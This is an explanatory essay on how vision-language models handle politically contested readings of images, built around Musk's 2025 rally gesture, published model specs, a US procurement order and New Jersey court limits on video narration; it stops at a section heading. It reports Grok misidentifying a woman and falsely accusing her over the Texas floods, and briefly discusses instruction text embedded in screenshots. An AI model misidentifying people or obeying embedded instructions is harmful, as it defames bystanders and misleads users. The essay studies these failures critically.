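# How vision-language models should handle politically contested interpretations of images

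## What is disputed when people disagree about an image

On 20 January 2025, Elon Musk made a gesture with his right arm while speaking at a Washington rally celebrating Donald Trump's second inauguration. Some viewers saw a Nazi salute, others an awkward gesture of thanks, and Americans are split largely along party lines. People show photographs and clips of such moments to vision-language models and ask what the person is doing. These are AI models that take images or video together with text and answer in text. A model can commit, by stating one reading as the answer, or hedge, by qualifying a reading or giving several without choosing among them. Which it should do depends first on what people disagree about.

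According to the Associated Press report *Musk's straight-arm gesture embraced by right-wing extremists regardless of what he meant*, Musk thanked the crowd "for making it happen", brought his right hand to his chest and extended the arm straight out and up. He then turned around, made a similar movement facing the other way, and said "My heart goes out to you." Fortune (2025) likewise reports that he slapped his chest and raised his right arm diagonally upward twice before saying this.

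People disagreed about what to call Musk's gesture. *Trump, Musk, and the Limits of Attention* (CJR, 2025) lists some of the labels in circulation within three days: a Nazi salute, a Roman salute, a "straight-arm gesture", a "horrific Sieg Heil", and a "socially awkward autistic man's wave to the crowd".

Grok, the chatbot built by Musk's company xAI, also produced a label. Landymore reported in *Elon Musk's Grok AI Analyzes His Nazi Salute* that Grok was asked for one word naming the ideology it would relate most closely to the gesture, and that it answered "Fascism". Landymore treated this as a verdict on what Musk had done, and NPR later wrote in *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* that Grok had "identified" the gestures as "Fascism". But the question was about the closest ideology, and someone convinced that Musk was only waving could give the same answer,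 since people associate a stiff right arm with fascism whatever the person raising it intends. The answer doesn't settle whether Musk gave a salute, whether he meant to, or whether he did anything wrong.

### Four kinds of statement

Those open questions call for different kinds of answer, and most of the confusion about the gesture comes from running them together.

| Kind of statement | What it asserts | Examples for Musk's gesture |
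|---|---|---|
| Visible description | What a viewer can see, without naming the act | "He extended his right arm out and up, twice." |
| Act label | That what the viewer sees belongs to a known kind of act | "He gave a Nazi salute." "He waved." |
| Intent claim | What the person meant to do or express | "He was signalling to the far right." "He was thanking the crowd." |
| Judgement | That the act was right, wrong, justified or blameworthy | "It was a disgrace." "He did nothing wrong." |

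Describing what is visible is mostly easy, but accounts of the same gesture can still differ. The Associated Press describes Musk's palm as facing down, while the fact-checking site PolitiFact describes it as "slightly raised". This small difference matters because, according to PolitiFact, the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that monitors antisemitism, defines the Nazi salute as an outstretched right arm with the palm down. One account also says Musk "slapped" his hand on his chest, while the other says he "put his right hand to his heart". Both phrases fit the video, but the second leans towards the explanation he gave a moment later. A model told to "just describe" an image may therefore still choose words that favour one side.

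People openly disagree about the step from description to act label. The ADL's definition mentions only an arm and a palm, so if the palm faced down, the label would follow from the description, whatever Musk was thinking. Yet the ADL said that Musk seemed to have made "an awkward gesture in a moment of enthusiasm, not a Nazi salute". Its former director Abe Foxman, quoted in The Forward, called it a "Heil Hitler Nazi salute". Kurt Braddock, who studies extremism at American University, told the Associated Press that it was a fascist salute and that "people shouldn't doubt what they saw", which treats the label as if it were part of the visible description.

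Part of this disagreement may be about the phrase "Nazi salute". It can name a physical form, which a person can make without intending to, or an act of communication, which a person performs only by meaning it. Two people who agree about every frame of the video and about Musk's state of mind could therefore still disagree about the sentence "he gave a Nazi salute". A model can clear up that part by stating which use it has in mind. The rest is a real disagreement, since the form alone does not decide the label for most people. PolitiFact recounts that social media users answered the criticism of Musk with pictures of Barack Obama, Kamala Harris, Taylor Swift and others holding their arms in similar positions. A still image of a raised arm is consistent with many acts, and a viewer needs the movement before and after, the setting and the words to tell them apart.

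Intent is a separate question from what to call the gesture, as the experts in the Associated Press report show. Efraim Zuroff, a retired Nazi hunter, identified it as a Nazi salute but left the intent open, saying it raised questions about Musk's "motivations, or his ignorance". Jared Holt, an analyst of online hate, doubted that Musk did it on purpose, because it would have been an act of self-sabotage, and he pointed to Musk's words about his heart going out to the crowd. Neither of Holt's reasons depends on the angle of the arm. Musk's later statements also bear on intent, though explanations given under criticism call for caution.

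White nationalists celebrated the gesture online, and Braddock cited their response to support his reading. Their reaction is good evidence of how one audience took the gesture but much weaker evidence of what Musk meant, since an audience can misread a speaker. A model can report such reactions as facts without adopting the label they imply.

Some critics judged Musk's gesture without first settling what he intended. Brian Levin, who founded a centre for the study of hate at California State University, San Bernardino, argued that even an accidental gesture of this kind can hurt people, and that a public figure who makes one on Inauguration Day owes an explanation. Halie Soifer of the Jewish Democratic Council of America, in a statement carried by The Forward, hedged her description of the gesture but not her judgement, writing that Musk "appeared to" give the salute and calling it a good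 day for antisemites. The ADL wrote only that the gesture seemed not to be a Nazi salute. It also withheld blame and asked all sides for "a bit of grace, perhaps even the benefit of the doubt".

### Where a model's answer comes from

In a vision-language model, the vision encoder divides an image into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A connecting layer converts these lists into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model then receives a single sequence containing the converted image, the user's question, any caption or post that came with the image, and usually a system prompt, which is a set of instructions from the developer that the user may never see. From this sequence, it computes the probability of each possible next piece of a word, selects one, appends it to the sequence and repeats.

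A vision-language model contains a language model that has learned from an enormous amount of text, including news, before a user submits an image. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe the usual method as starting with a strong language model, then training on pairs of images and texts, and then on conversations about images. Some chatbots also search the internet as they answer. A reply about a photograph can therefore draw on the pixels, the caption, the user's phrasing, the developer's instructions, and news from training or an internet search, and the reply need not show how much each contributed.

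Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, measured some of those proportions. They assembled 2,765 questions in which a picture and a passage of text support different answers; in one, the passage describes a grey sky and the photograph shows a blue one. They then blurred the picture in steps, replaced growing shares of the words in the passage at random, and recorded which answer each of four openly available models preferred. Blur pushed the models towards the text, and scrambled words pushed them towards the picture. The shift was mostly gradual, and a simple sum predicts it well:

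s = β_T · e_T + β_V · e_V + π₀

Here s is the model's final preference between two answers, expressed as log-odds, so zero means indifference. The terms e_T and e_V are the evidence from the text and the image, each calculated from the model's preference when it has only that source. The weights β_T and β_V reflect how heavily the model counts each source, and π₀ is its preference before it receives either. When both sources were degraded in combinations not used to fit the sum, it accounted for 80 to 86 per cent of the variation for three of the four models and 69 per cent for the fourth. The rival hypothesis, that a model follows whichever source it is surer of, accounted for only 45 to 61 per cent.

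This example applies the sum to a disputed gesture, using invented numbers. Positive values favour "salute" and negative values favour "wave". The picture favours neither, the model has no prior leaning, and both weights are 1. If a post above the picture calls the gesture a salute, and that counts for 2, the log-odds are 2 and the probability of "salute" is about 88 per cent. If a post above the same picture calls it a wave with equal force, the probability of "salute" falls to about 12 per cent.

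It is unclear how well this carries over to politics, because Barua and colleagues tested photographs, street scenes and scanned documents, not disputed acts by politicians. On their account, models often follow the text because it supplies stronger evidence, and may do so even while giving more weight to images. A caption reading "Musk gives Nazi salute" is very strong evidence in that sense, because it contains the answer. Their result corrects the common simplification that these models have "blind faith in text", a phrase from earlier work that *V-FAT* (2026), a benchmark for conflicts between text and images, repeats.

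Models also sometimes answer from stored knowledge when a picture contradicts common sense, according to research surveyed in *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026). For political pictures, the most direct evidence comes from Yang and colleagues, who put politically sensitive Chinese subjects to nine models and counted how often the answers advanced the government's official narrative. One answer called a column of tanks on a Beijing avenue a "military parade", an act label presented as a description of what is visible. Answers advanced the official narrative 36.5 per cent of the time when the researchers named a subject without showing a picture, and 9.8 per cent of the time when they showed the picture without the name. The rate was also higher for Chinese prompts (16 per cent) than for English ones (6 per cent).

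Yang and colleagues also reduced fourteen famous images to silhouettes. The outline of a 1989 hunger-strike photograph still prompted the official framing in 9 of 54 trials, while the outlines of a cat, a child and a formal portrait never did. The counts are small, and silhouettes as a group rarely prompted this framing, but the results support the researchers' conclusion that recognising the subject does more to prompt it than visual detail does.

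Musk at a lectern is easy to recognise. Once a model has matched the picture to the event, its answer can draw on everything that journalists and commentators wrote about that event. It is unclear from Landymore's article whether Grok received an image at all, and a model could easily answer "Fascism" without one. It would therefore be a mistake to treat a model's answer as independent evidence about the gesture, since it may repeat the press coverage that the two sides are already arguing about.

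### Blurred, forged and misidentified images

Some arguments about a picture are not contested readings and need different handling. When an image is blurred, the dispute is over what is visible, and a sharper recording would help. The risk is that a model answers despite the blur. In experiments by Barua and colleagues, mild blur on scanned documents was enough to make one model switch from the answer in the image to the answer in the accompanying text. In that situation, a user who asks about the picture gets a paraphrase of the caption.

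Disputes about forgery concern whether the record is genuine. After the rally, people shared a post in which Musk supposedly wrote that Trump's movement would succeed where Nazi Germany had failed. He never posted it, and PolitiFact rated the claim false. A model has no reason to present both sides of this question, regardless of how divided the public is over Musk.

A mistaken identification is an error about who or what an image shows. In July 2025 Grok linked a woman in a screenshot to a particular X account and accused her of celebrating the deaths of children in recent floods in Texas. NPR found what appears to be the same video posted on TikTok in 2021, four years before the floods, and the woman seems to have had no connection with the X account. A search for the original was enough to show that Grok had misidentified both the person and the event.

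In a contested reading, people accept that the recording is genuine, agree on who is in it, and can see it clearly enough, but still interpret it differently. Musk's gesture is close to a pure case, except for a minor question about his palm. Other cases are more mixed.

One disputed case is the killing of Renee Good. On 7 January 2026, Jonathan Ross, an officer of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), shot and killed Good, 37, in her car in Minneapolis while bystanders, Good's wife and Ross were filming. According to *'That's fine, I'm not mad at you'* (Santana, Sullivan and Dell'Orto, 2026), Ross's video shows Good reversing briefly, turning the wheel towards the passenger side and driving ahead as Ross, near the front of the car on the driver's side, opens fire. Vice President JD Vance said the video showed self-defence, an argument Minneapolis mayor Jacob Frey called "garbage".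 By October, CBS News was reporting civil suits by Good's family against the federal government.

People interpret the recording from Ross's camera differently, and it also has a gap, because the camera swings up to the sky around the moment he fires. It is also harder than in Musk's case to separate the label for the act from claims about intent and judgements. A model that calls the shooting "self-defence" in its own voice labels the act, attributes a purpose to Ross and implies that he was justified.

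## What published rules for AI models already require

Several AI companies publish documents describing how their models should behave. OpenAI has the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's "formal framework for model behavior." Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. A US executive order of July 2025 also sets conditions on the AI that federal agencies buy. These texts mostly concern topics that people raise in words, so applying them to a photograph and the question "Is this man giving a Nazi salute?" takes some interpretation.

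OpenAI's newest Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which copies the company's notices, lists no later revision up to 24 November. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the new version reorganises the guidance around five underlying values. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about.

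The October 2025 release of OpenAI's Model Spec covered contested topics with detailed rules and dozens of worked examples. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list further revisions in December 2025 and August 2026, the latest of which changed some default behaviours. The October 2025 wording shows OpenAI's approach and is probably still a good guide to the current rules, though it may not match them. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new Spec "philosophically and practically similar" to the old one. He also complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases, and a disputed gesture is a difficult case.

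### Fact, opinion or something in between

OpenAI (2025) gave its models separate rules for factual questions, moral questions, personal preferences and creative work. When asked a factual question, such as whether the Earth is flat, the model should emphasise the position with the strongest evidence. When asked a moral question, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally present the context and the differing views without taking a stance, though it should state clearly that genocide and slavery are wrong.

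Which rule applies to the salute question depends on what the user wants to know. If the user is asking whether the man's arm is straight, the factual rule applies and the model can answer. If the user is asking whether the act was a disgrace, the moral rule applies and the model should not give its own judgement. What to call the act is harder to classify, because none of OpenAI's kinds of question covers one that looks factual but depends partly on what a phrase means.

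Under the 2025 Spec, a model discussing a topic with several perspectives was supposed to describe the significant ones fairly, give the strongest arguments for each, and allocate attention in proportion to "their level of acceptance and evidential support". Those two measures can conflict. If 45 per cent of the public accepts a reading that the recording hardly supports, that reading would deserve nearly half of the answer based on acceptance but only a sentence based on evidence. OpenAI did not explain which measure should take priority, and when opinion is split along partisan lines, that choice largely determines what the user reads.

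OpenAI also warned against "false neutrality" where there is no "valid opposing perspective". Its example was whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, to which the model should just answer yes. This is sensible but doesn't help much with Musk's gesture, because many people on each side think the other has no valid perspective. The rule needs a test of validity that doesn't depend on the tester's politics.

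Refusing to answer is easier to rule out. Under the heading "No topic is off limits", OpenAI treated refusal to discuss a polarising event as an agenda in itself. In its example, a user asks about the story of Tiananmen Square. The approved answer refers to the "protests and massacre" of 1989, and OpenAI marked both a refusal and an answer about the square's cultural importance as violations. The Chinese government rejects the word "massacre", so a powerful party's objection is not enough to require hedging. The example rules out changing the subject when a user asks about Musk's gesture, but it doesn't show that a model should commit to an interpretation, since the evidence that soldiers killed protesters in Beijing is far stronger than the evidence for any interpretation of the gesture. The Spec's ban on praising violent extremism doesn't justify refusing either, because the Spec allows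 factual discussion of such subjects.

Anthropic's constitution has similar rules and a similar tension. Anthropic wants people across the political spectrum to see Claude as fair. By default, Claude should give balanced information on political questions, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and, like most professionals dealing with the public, generally keep its own views on hot-button issues to itself. It should present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. But Anthropic also counts deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy as a failure of honesty.

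"Some people see a Nazi salute and others see an awkward wave" is true and meets the demand for balance. It also meets the demand for honesty if Claude's other evidence is evenly matched, in which case Claude can stop there, but it is evasive if that evidence clearly favours one reading. Reticence suits abortion, where people differ over values, more easily than it suits labelling an act, where a recording exists and some answers are better supported than others.

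OpenAI made its objectivity rule a default that users and developers may override. In one of its examples, a developer instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the model does so. OpenAI noted that the user may not know about such an instruction. A company could presumably use the same model to build an app that always calls Musk's gesture a salute, or one that always calls it a wave, although OpenAI's usage policies forbid some kinds of intentional deception.

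### How certain the answer should sound

The 2025 Spec's rule of thumb was to communicate uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, influence what the user does. The model should take more care when it is less sure and when an error would do more harm. Here, an error could seriously harm the person in the picture. OpenAI wanted to reduce errors such as giving out inaccurate and potentially damaging information about a person, which social media may then amplify. If the photograph shows a teacher at a protest rather than a billionaire at a rally, wrongly calling a gesture a salute could lead to the teacher losing their job. Denying a real salute also harms people, such as those it was meant to frighten.

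OpenAI ranked the possible outcomes in this order, from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. To see what the ranking leaves open, let p be the model's probability that its preferred reading is right. Let G be the benefit of being confident instead of hedged when that reading is right, and L the extra harm of being confident instead of hedged when it is wrong. Confidence is then the better policy when

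p · G > (1 − p) · L, which is the same as p > L / (G + L).

If G and L are equal, the model should commit above 50 per cent. If L is nine times G, it should commit only above 90 per cent. The ranking implies that G and L are both positive but doesn't give their sizes, so it is as consistent with a threshold of 55 per cent as with one of 95. The ranking also assumes that a right answer exists. There is one for the position of Musk's arm and, at least in principle, for what he intended. For the act label, there is one only once the model has defined "Nazi salute".

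Under the Spec, a model can often handle an ambiguous question by guessing the meaning and stating its assumption. When a user asks about colleges in Rochester, for example, the model should list those in Rochester, New York, and invite a correction if the user meant another city. A model asked about a salute can likewise explain that it takes the question to be about the gesture's physical form and answer on that basis, without making the user clarify first.

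The closest guidance on intent is an example in which a user asks why one company wants to acquire another, and neither company has confirmed a reason. OpenAI rejected an answer that states the motive as fact and one that dismisses the question as speculation. The approved answer gives the reported reasons, suggests other possible ones, and notes the lack of official confirmation. A model applying this to Musk's gesture would tell the user what he said at the time, what he said later, and what observers have inferred, without claiming to know what he intended. The parallel is imperfect because a company's confirmation would normally settle the question about the takeover, while Musk's own denial would not settle the question about his gesture.

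A model that describes only what is visible may break another rule. The 2025 Spec classed deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding as a lie by omission. A description is a good start to an answer, but it is seldom enough under this rule. If a user asks about a Nazi salute, the reply "The man has extended his right arm" may be true, but it leaves out that the meaning of the gesture is disputed and that the man told the crowd "My heart goes out to you" straight afterwards.

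OpenAI's rule against sycophancy, meaning flattery or agreement for its own sake, also required that the factual parts of an answer not depend on how the user phrases the question. "Why did he give a Nazi salute?" and "Why is the media lying about his wave?" should therefore produce the same account of what the recording shows. Both questions assume something that is in dispute, and OpenAI says the August 2026 revision clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises.

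Demands for a one-word answer are harder to handle. In one of the 2025 examples, a user asks whether misgendering one person would be acceptable if it stopped a nuclear war and allows only "yes" or "no". The approved answer is "yes". In another, a user insists that the model pick a side in a debate, and the approved answer jokingly flips an imaginary coin. Neither approach suits the salute question, because one word would hide the difference between the gesture's form and its intent, and a coin flip would make light of a real accusation. The instructions for Grok that xAI published in 2025 included a more useful rule. If a user demanded a particular format for the answer to a subjective political question, Grok could ignore the restriction and look for a non-partisan answer. Under that rule, Grok would not have had to give a one-word answer when a user asked which ideology was closest to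 Musk's gesture.

### Naming the man in the picture

The question refers to "this man" without naming him, but who he is can change what the gesture means. A raised arm from a member of a neo-Nazi group at a march means something different from the same gesture by an actor playing a Nazi officer. Only someone who knows that the man is Musk can take into account his words at the rally, his politics and his later statements.

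Developers have restricted the use of their models to identify people in images. In the 2023 system card for GPT-4V, an early vision-language model, OpenAI reported that it had trained the model to refuse requests to identify people from their pictures. It had also trained the model to refuse "ungrounded inferences", conclusions about a person that neither the image nor the accompanying text supports. Anthropic's documentation for developers has ruled out using Claude to name people in images. In instructions published in 2024, Anthropic directed Claude to respond as if it were completely face-blind. If a user supplied a name, Claude could discuss the named person but not confirm that this was the person in the picture.

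The privacy section of the 2025 Model Spec allowed generally public information about public figures and forbade private details. Its examples were about phone numbers, home addresses and similar records, and the section did not mention faces.

There are good reasons for these restrictions. A model that names anyone from a photograph would let a stranger identify a woman on a train or a protester in a crowd. A mistaken identification can also attach an accusation to the wrong person, as happened when Grok misidentified the woman in the Texas floods case. Still, the restrictions make contested gestures harder to handle. If the user names Musk or supplies a caption, a model following Anthropic's 2024 instructions can treat the identification as the user's premise and discuss the public record. If the user supplies only the picture, the model must answer from what is visible, such as the arm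 and the setting.

Even if a model is told not to name a face, what it has learned about the person may affect its answer, as recognition sometimes did with the silhouettes that Yang and colleagues tested. An answer that only appears to be based on the photograph would fit poorly with the transparency that OpenAI and Anthropic both demand. A model that can't name the man should at least avoid conclusions that only his identity could support.

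Inferring beliefs from appearance is different from naming. "He is extending his arm with the palm down" describes the picture, while "he is a fascist" attributes a belief to him. A single gesture rarely supports the second statement, which makes it an ungrounded inference. The European Union's AI Act also prohibits systems that use biometric data to sort individuals by their inferred political opinions or religious beliefs. Discussing the meaning of one public gesture is a different activity from the classification the Act targets, but the concern is related because a model can describe a person's appearance correctly and still be badly wrong about what the person believes.

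### Conditions on the AI that US agencies buy

President Trump's executive order of 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, directs agencies to buy only large language models developed according to two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model should answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", it should be a nonpartisan tool, and its developer should not intentionally build partisan judgements into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order defines these models by their ability to respond in natural language, so it covers vision-language models that answer in text.

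In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal purchasing rules, issued guidance requiring agencies to obtain at least a vendor's acceptable use policy, model or system documentation, guidance for users, and a way for users to report outputs that breach the principles. For some purchases, agencies may ask for more, including the results of bias evaluations. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures. The order lets vendors show that they are open about any ideological judgements by disclosing system prompts, specifications or evaluations, so a document like the Model Spec can serve as evidence of compliance. These requirements apply to federal sales and don't regulate what a chatbot tells the public, although a company may prefer to train one model for both markets.

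For the salute question, the truth-seeking principle favours an answer that separates what the recording shows from what remains uncertain. The neutrality principle is harder to apply. A developer could be accused of building in a partisan judgement whether it trained its model to call Musk's gesture a Nazi salute or to deny that it was one. A model might also commit to either label because of the news it learned from, and the ban covers only what developers do intentionally. Enforcement is also a problem, because the agencies that decide whether a vendor has complied answer to the president whose inauguration the rally was celebrating.

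### When the question comes with a picture

The image examples in the 2025 Spec dealt mainly with legibility and physical danger. In one, a user shows the model a blurry pill bottle and asks what the medicine is for. The model should ask for the name on the label, and OpenAI marked both a bare refusal and a guess of "ibuprofen" as violations. In another, the user is chopping vegetables, and the model should mention that their grip appears loose. These examples apply to the part of the salute question that depends on what is visible. If the photograph is too blurred to show the palm, the model should say so and ask for a better copy or the video. Neither example helps with the rest of the question about Musk, because his gesture is disputed even though the recording is clear.

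Under OpenAI's chain of command, the system for deciding which instructions a model follows, instructions inside an image have no authority by default. If a screenshot includes the words "call this a Nazi salute", the model should not obey them. But a caption reading "Musk gives Nazi salute" is a claim rather than an instruction, and the chain of command doesn't determine how far the model should believe it. This gap matters because experiments by Barua and colleagues suggest that such a caption can largely determine the model's answer.

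The rule on fairness needs the most adaptation for images. OpenAI placed it at the highest level of authority, where neither users nor developers can override it, and it required "the same reasoning and standards across similar situations". In OpenAI's example, two students submit the same proof under the names Mike and Maria, and the model must give both the same score. With text, a tester can change only the name. Two photographs of politicians with raised arms differ in angle, timing, setting and the words spoken, so a tester must decide which differences matter before judging whether the model was fair. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published measurements of political bias, but matched pairs are harder to build with pictures than with sentences.

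A model can apply the same standard to two politicians and still label their gestures differently. If one has praised Hitler and the other has not, that is evidence about intent, and the model may use it. Party membership alone is much weaker evidence. A model that calls the same movement a salute from a Republican and a wave from a Democrat, when nothing else differs, is basing its answer on party alone.

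## Describing before interpreting: how courts limit commentary on video

None of these company rules defines where describing a picture becomes interpreting it. American courts have had to define this because prosecutors often ask a detective to tell a jury what a recording shows. Usually the detective knows the event only from the video, which the jurors can watch for themselves. When someone who has studied a recording but did not witness the event describes the recording in court, the testimony is called narration evidence.

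Such testimony can help jurors notice things they might miss. In *State v. Watson* (2023), Chief Justice Rabner of the New Jersey Supreme Court thought it unreasonable to expect jurors to take in every part of a complex incident, "or even a fleeting gesture in a simple scene". But a narrator can also decide the case for them. If a detective says that a dark shape is a gun, jurors may defer to the police, or suspect that the detective knows something they don't.

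### The four limits in *State v. Watson*

In January 2017, a man in a baseball cap and gloves walked into a bank in North Brunswick, New Jersey, and put a note reading "everything now" on the counter. He left with $5,772, and the bank's cameras recorded the whole 57-second robbery. At Quintin Watson's trial for the robbery, the lead detective, Sergeant Frank Vitelli, narrated the footage as the jury watched. He had not witnessed the robbery but had watched the video "numerous times". When the prosecutor asked "What do you see?", Vitelli described how the man came in, took off a glove, held the note with two fingers and pushed the outer door open with his left elbow on the way out. He also gave his opinion that the suspect "was very careful" about leaving evidence behind.

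The jury convicted Watson. The New Jersey Supreme Court unanimously ordered a new trial because of the way a teller had identified him in the courtroom, so it never had to decide whether the narration alone would have spoiled the verdict. It did set four limits for future narrators:

- No running commentary. Lawyers must ask focused questions about particular details. "What do you see?" is too broad, because it invites a play-by-play.
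- Objective description only. A narrator may describe what appears on the recording but may not offer opinions about it.
- No views on reasonably disputed facts. If one side reasonably contends that the video does not show a certain act, the narrator may not testify that it does.
- No inferences, including any drawn from other evidence. Lawyers can argue for those in their closing speeches.

Rabner used the robber's exit to illustrate the difference between description and opinion. A narrator may tell the jury that the individual opened the door with his elbow, provided nobody reasonably disputes it, but not that he did so "to avoid leaving fingerprints". The man had just put his bare left hand on two other door handles, which makes that explanation less obvious. Jurors who hear the explanation may stop looking before they weigh the elbow against the bare hand.

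In another of Rabner's examples, a drunk-driving case, an investigator may point out that a bartender served a customer with a thick beard at 11:15, 11:45 and 12:20, but may not add that the customer had been drinking heavily for an hour and a half. "Served" and "opened the door" are both act labels. A narrator may therefore use ordinary words for an act, rather than describe only the positions of arms and hands, until somebody has good reason to contest those words. A model can follow the same practice. If nobody has reason to doubt that a woman on a station platform is waving, the model should say that she is waving.

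Rabner also criticised Vitelli for phrases such as "it appears the suspect removes the glove", which made a statement of fact sound like an opinion. That advice needs adapting for a model, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules both require honesty about uncertainty. A model can meet both demands by stating the reason for its doubt. For example, it can say "The photograph is too blurred to show his palm", which is a factual statement about the photograph. If it instead says "It appears that his palm is down", the user can't tell whether the picture is unclear, the man's gesture is ambiguous or the model is just being cautious.

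### What makes a dispute reasonable

The limit on disputed facts would be easy to abuse without the word "reasonably". A defendant could deny that the door opened, that the man had an elbow in the frame, or that the building was a bank, and the detective would have nothing left to describe. Rabner required disputes to be reasonable so that a party couldn't contest everything on a recording in bad faith.

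New Jersey courts address video narration before the trial starts. The side that wants narration gives the other a written summary of what the witness will say. The lawyers try to narrow their differences, and the judge settles whatever remains, with a hearing if necessary. In a 2025 murder case, the trial judge added that the objecting party has to show an actual, good-faith dispute about a particular fact.

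Good faith is a weak test for political disputes, though. It catches a defence lawyer who contests a fact as a tactic, but millions of people can sincerely believe something that a recording plainly contradicts. A model needs the stricter sense of "reasonable", in which something in the recording or its circumstances must support the objection. Nothing would support a denial that Musk raised his arm. Whether he gave a Nazi salute is open to reasonable dispute, even though either side may be wrong. People who say he did can cite the raised arm, while people who say he didn't can cite his hand on his chest and his words afterwards.

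The result of this test still depends on who applies it. Judges can also be too sure that a video leaves no room for disagreement. Critics said the US Supreme Court made this mistake in *Scott v. Harris* (2007), a case about a car chase.

When a court finds that a dispute over a video is reasonable, the narrator can't comment on the disputed point. The question goes to the jury, which has to reach a verdict. The *Watson* limits therefore don't support the idea that a disputed act has no correct label.

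### A bulge, a pair of sneakers and a flash of light

Three other New Jersey cases show how small a change of wording can take a narrator across the line.

In *State v. Higgs* (2023), a detective told the jury, based on his 27 years in law enforcement, that a bulge in the defendant's waistband on dashcam video appeared to be a firearm. The gun's location mattered because the detective's account contradicted a critical part of the defendant's testimony. The New Jersey Supreme Court held that the jurors could look at the bulge as well as he could, and that he had never examined the gun himself. It ordered a new trial on this and two other grounds, according to the summary from New Jersey Courts. The detective's experience gave him no knowledge of what was under this man's clothes. A model that has learned from a vast number of images of salutes is in a similar position. It may be very good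 at recognising the form of a salute, but that gives it no special knowledge of what a particular man was doing.

*State v. Amrit Singh* concerned a robbery at a petrol station by a man with a machete, whose face was covered. A detective who had helped to arrest Singh testified that the robber's sneakers on the video were similar to the pair Singh was wearing that night. Justice Fernandez-Vina (2021) found this testimony proper because the detective had seen the shoes himself and called them similar without claiming that they were the same pair. The detective had also twice referred to the man on the video as "the defendant". This was an error because the robber's identity was the whole dispute, but the majority thought it too fleeting to affect the verdict. Fernandez-Vina recommended neutral terms such as "the suspect" or "a person".

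A model could use the distinction between "similar" and "the same" to avoid the label, by saying that Musk's gesture resembles a Nazi salute. That is defensible if the model lists the features that match, such as the extended right arm, and those that don't, such as the hand brought to the chest first. Without that list, the model makes the accusation without having to defend it. Three of the seven judges objected even to the testimony about the sneakers. Justice LaVecchia wrote for them that the detective was "just someone who looked at the video after the fact", and that jurors could compare two pairs of shoes without him.

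*State v. Allen*, decided the same day as *Watson*, is the closest of the three cases to a dispute about a gesture, because everyone agreed that the defendant had moved but disagreed about what the movement was. Dante Allen ran from a police officer in Asbury Park with a gun in his hand, and the gun went off. The officer testified that Allen had turned and fired at him, while Allen testified that the gun went off by accident as he was trying to throw it onto a roof. A detective who had not been there narrated the surveillance footage, calling a white blip "the defendant firing the handgun" and describing the suspect as "turning towards the officer".

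In *State v. Dante C. Allen*, Justice Patterson (2023) held that the detective could properly have said that the video showed a weapon discharging at a particular place, but not that Allen turned towards the officer and fired. Saying "the gun discharged" is compatible with both Allen's account and the officer's, while saying "he fired the gun" adopts the officer's. "Towards the officer" was also weak because, as the detective mentioned, the officer was out of the frame from one of the camera angles.

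All seven judges agreed that the comments were improper, but they split four to three on whether they mattered. Patterson, writing for the majority, pointed to the other evidence, including a ballistics expert's finding that the gun would not fire unless somebody pulled the trigger completely. Justice Pierre-Louis replied in dissent that the footage was dark and grainy, and that the detective had given his opinion on the only question the jury had to resolve for the attempted murder charge. Her argument is the stronger one for a model, because a person who asks it about a clip usually has no ballistics expert to consult and may have to rely mostly on a loaded verb in the description.

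### Lighter and darker areas

The Superior Court of New Jersey's *State of New Jersey v. Paul J. Caneiro* (2025) applies the same limits to much poorer footage. Prosecutors accused Caneiro of murdering his brother, his brother's wife and their two children in November 2018, and of setting fire to his own house and his brother's. Home security cameras had recorded a vehicle at night, and the prosecution wanted three investigators to explain what the footage showed. The defence accepted that the investigators could explain where each camera pointed but objected to most of their other proposed testimony.

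In May 2025, the judge went through the footage camera by camera. A detective could point out the number and arrangement of a vehicle's taillights, where visible, but could not say that they matched a Porsche Macan, the model associated with Caneiro. He could say that overlapping cameras showed the same vehicle, which both sides accepted, but not that it was the one that had passed two hours earlier. Another officer could outline the shape of a silhouette behind a garage door and note when it came and went, but could not guess at its clothing. He could also draw attention to faint sounds, but not identify them.

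The order bars any statement that the video shows a vehicle of a specific colour but permits statements about "lighter or darker areas". The judge's written reasons nevertheless let the detective refer to a "light-colored vehicle". The two can just about be reconciled, since "light" is not a specific colour, but they show how fine a court's distinctions can become.

The most useful passage for a model concerns a dark patch on the side of the vehicle. The judge observed that the patch was indisputably there, whether it was a stripe, a shadow or a smudge. A model can do the same by listing the competing readings of an image and choosing words that are true under all of them. For example, "He extended his right arm" is true whether Musk was saluting or waving.

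This method makes a description less informative as the narrator tries to accommodate more readings. A user who asks about a politician's gesture learns nothing from a description of lighter and darker areas. Requiring that a dispute be reasonable limits this problem, because the description only has to fit readings that somebody can support. The restrictions also did not stop the prosecution from making its case. Both sides could still argue in their closing speeches about what the footage showed, and in February 2026 the jury found Caneiro guilty after a few hours, as Yates (2026) reported in *Man found guilty of killing his brother and his brother's entire family*.

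### Stricter and looser courts

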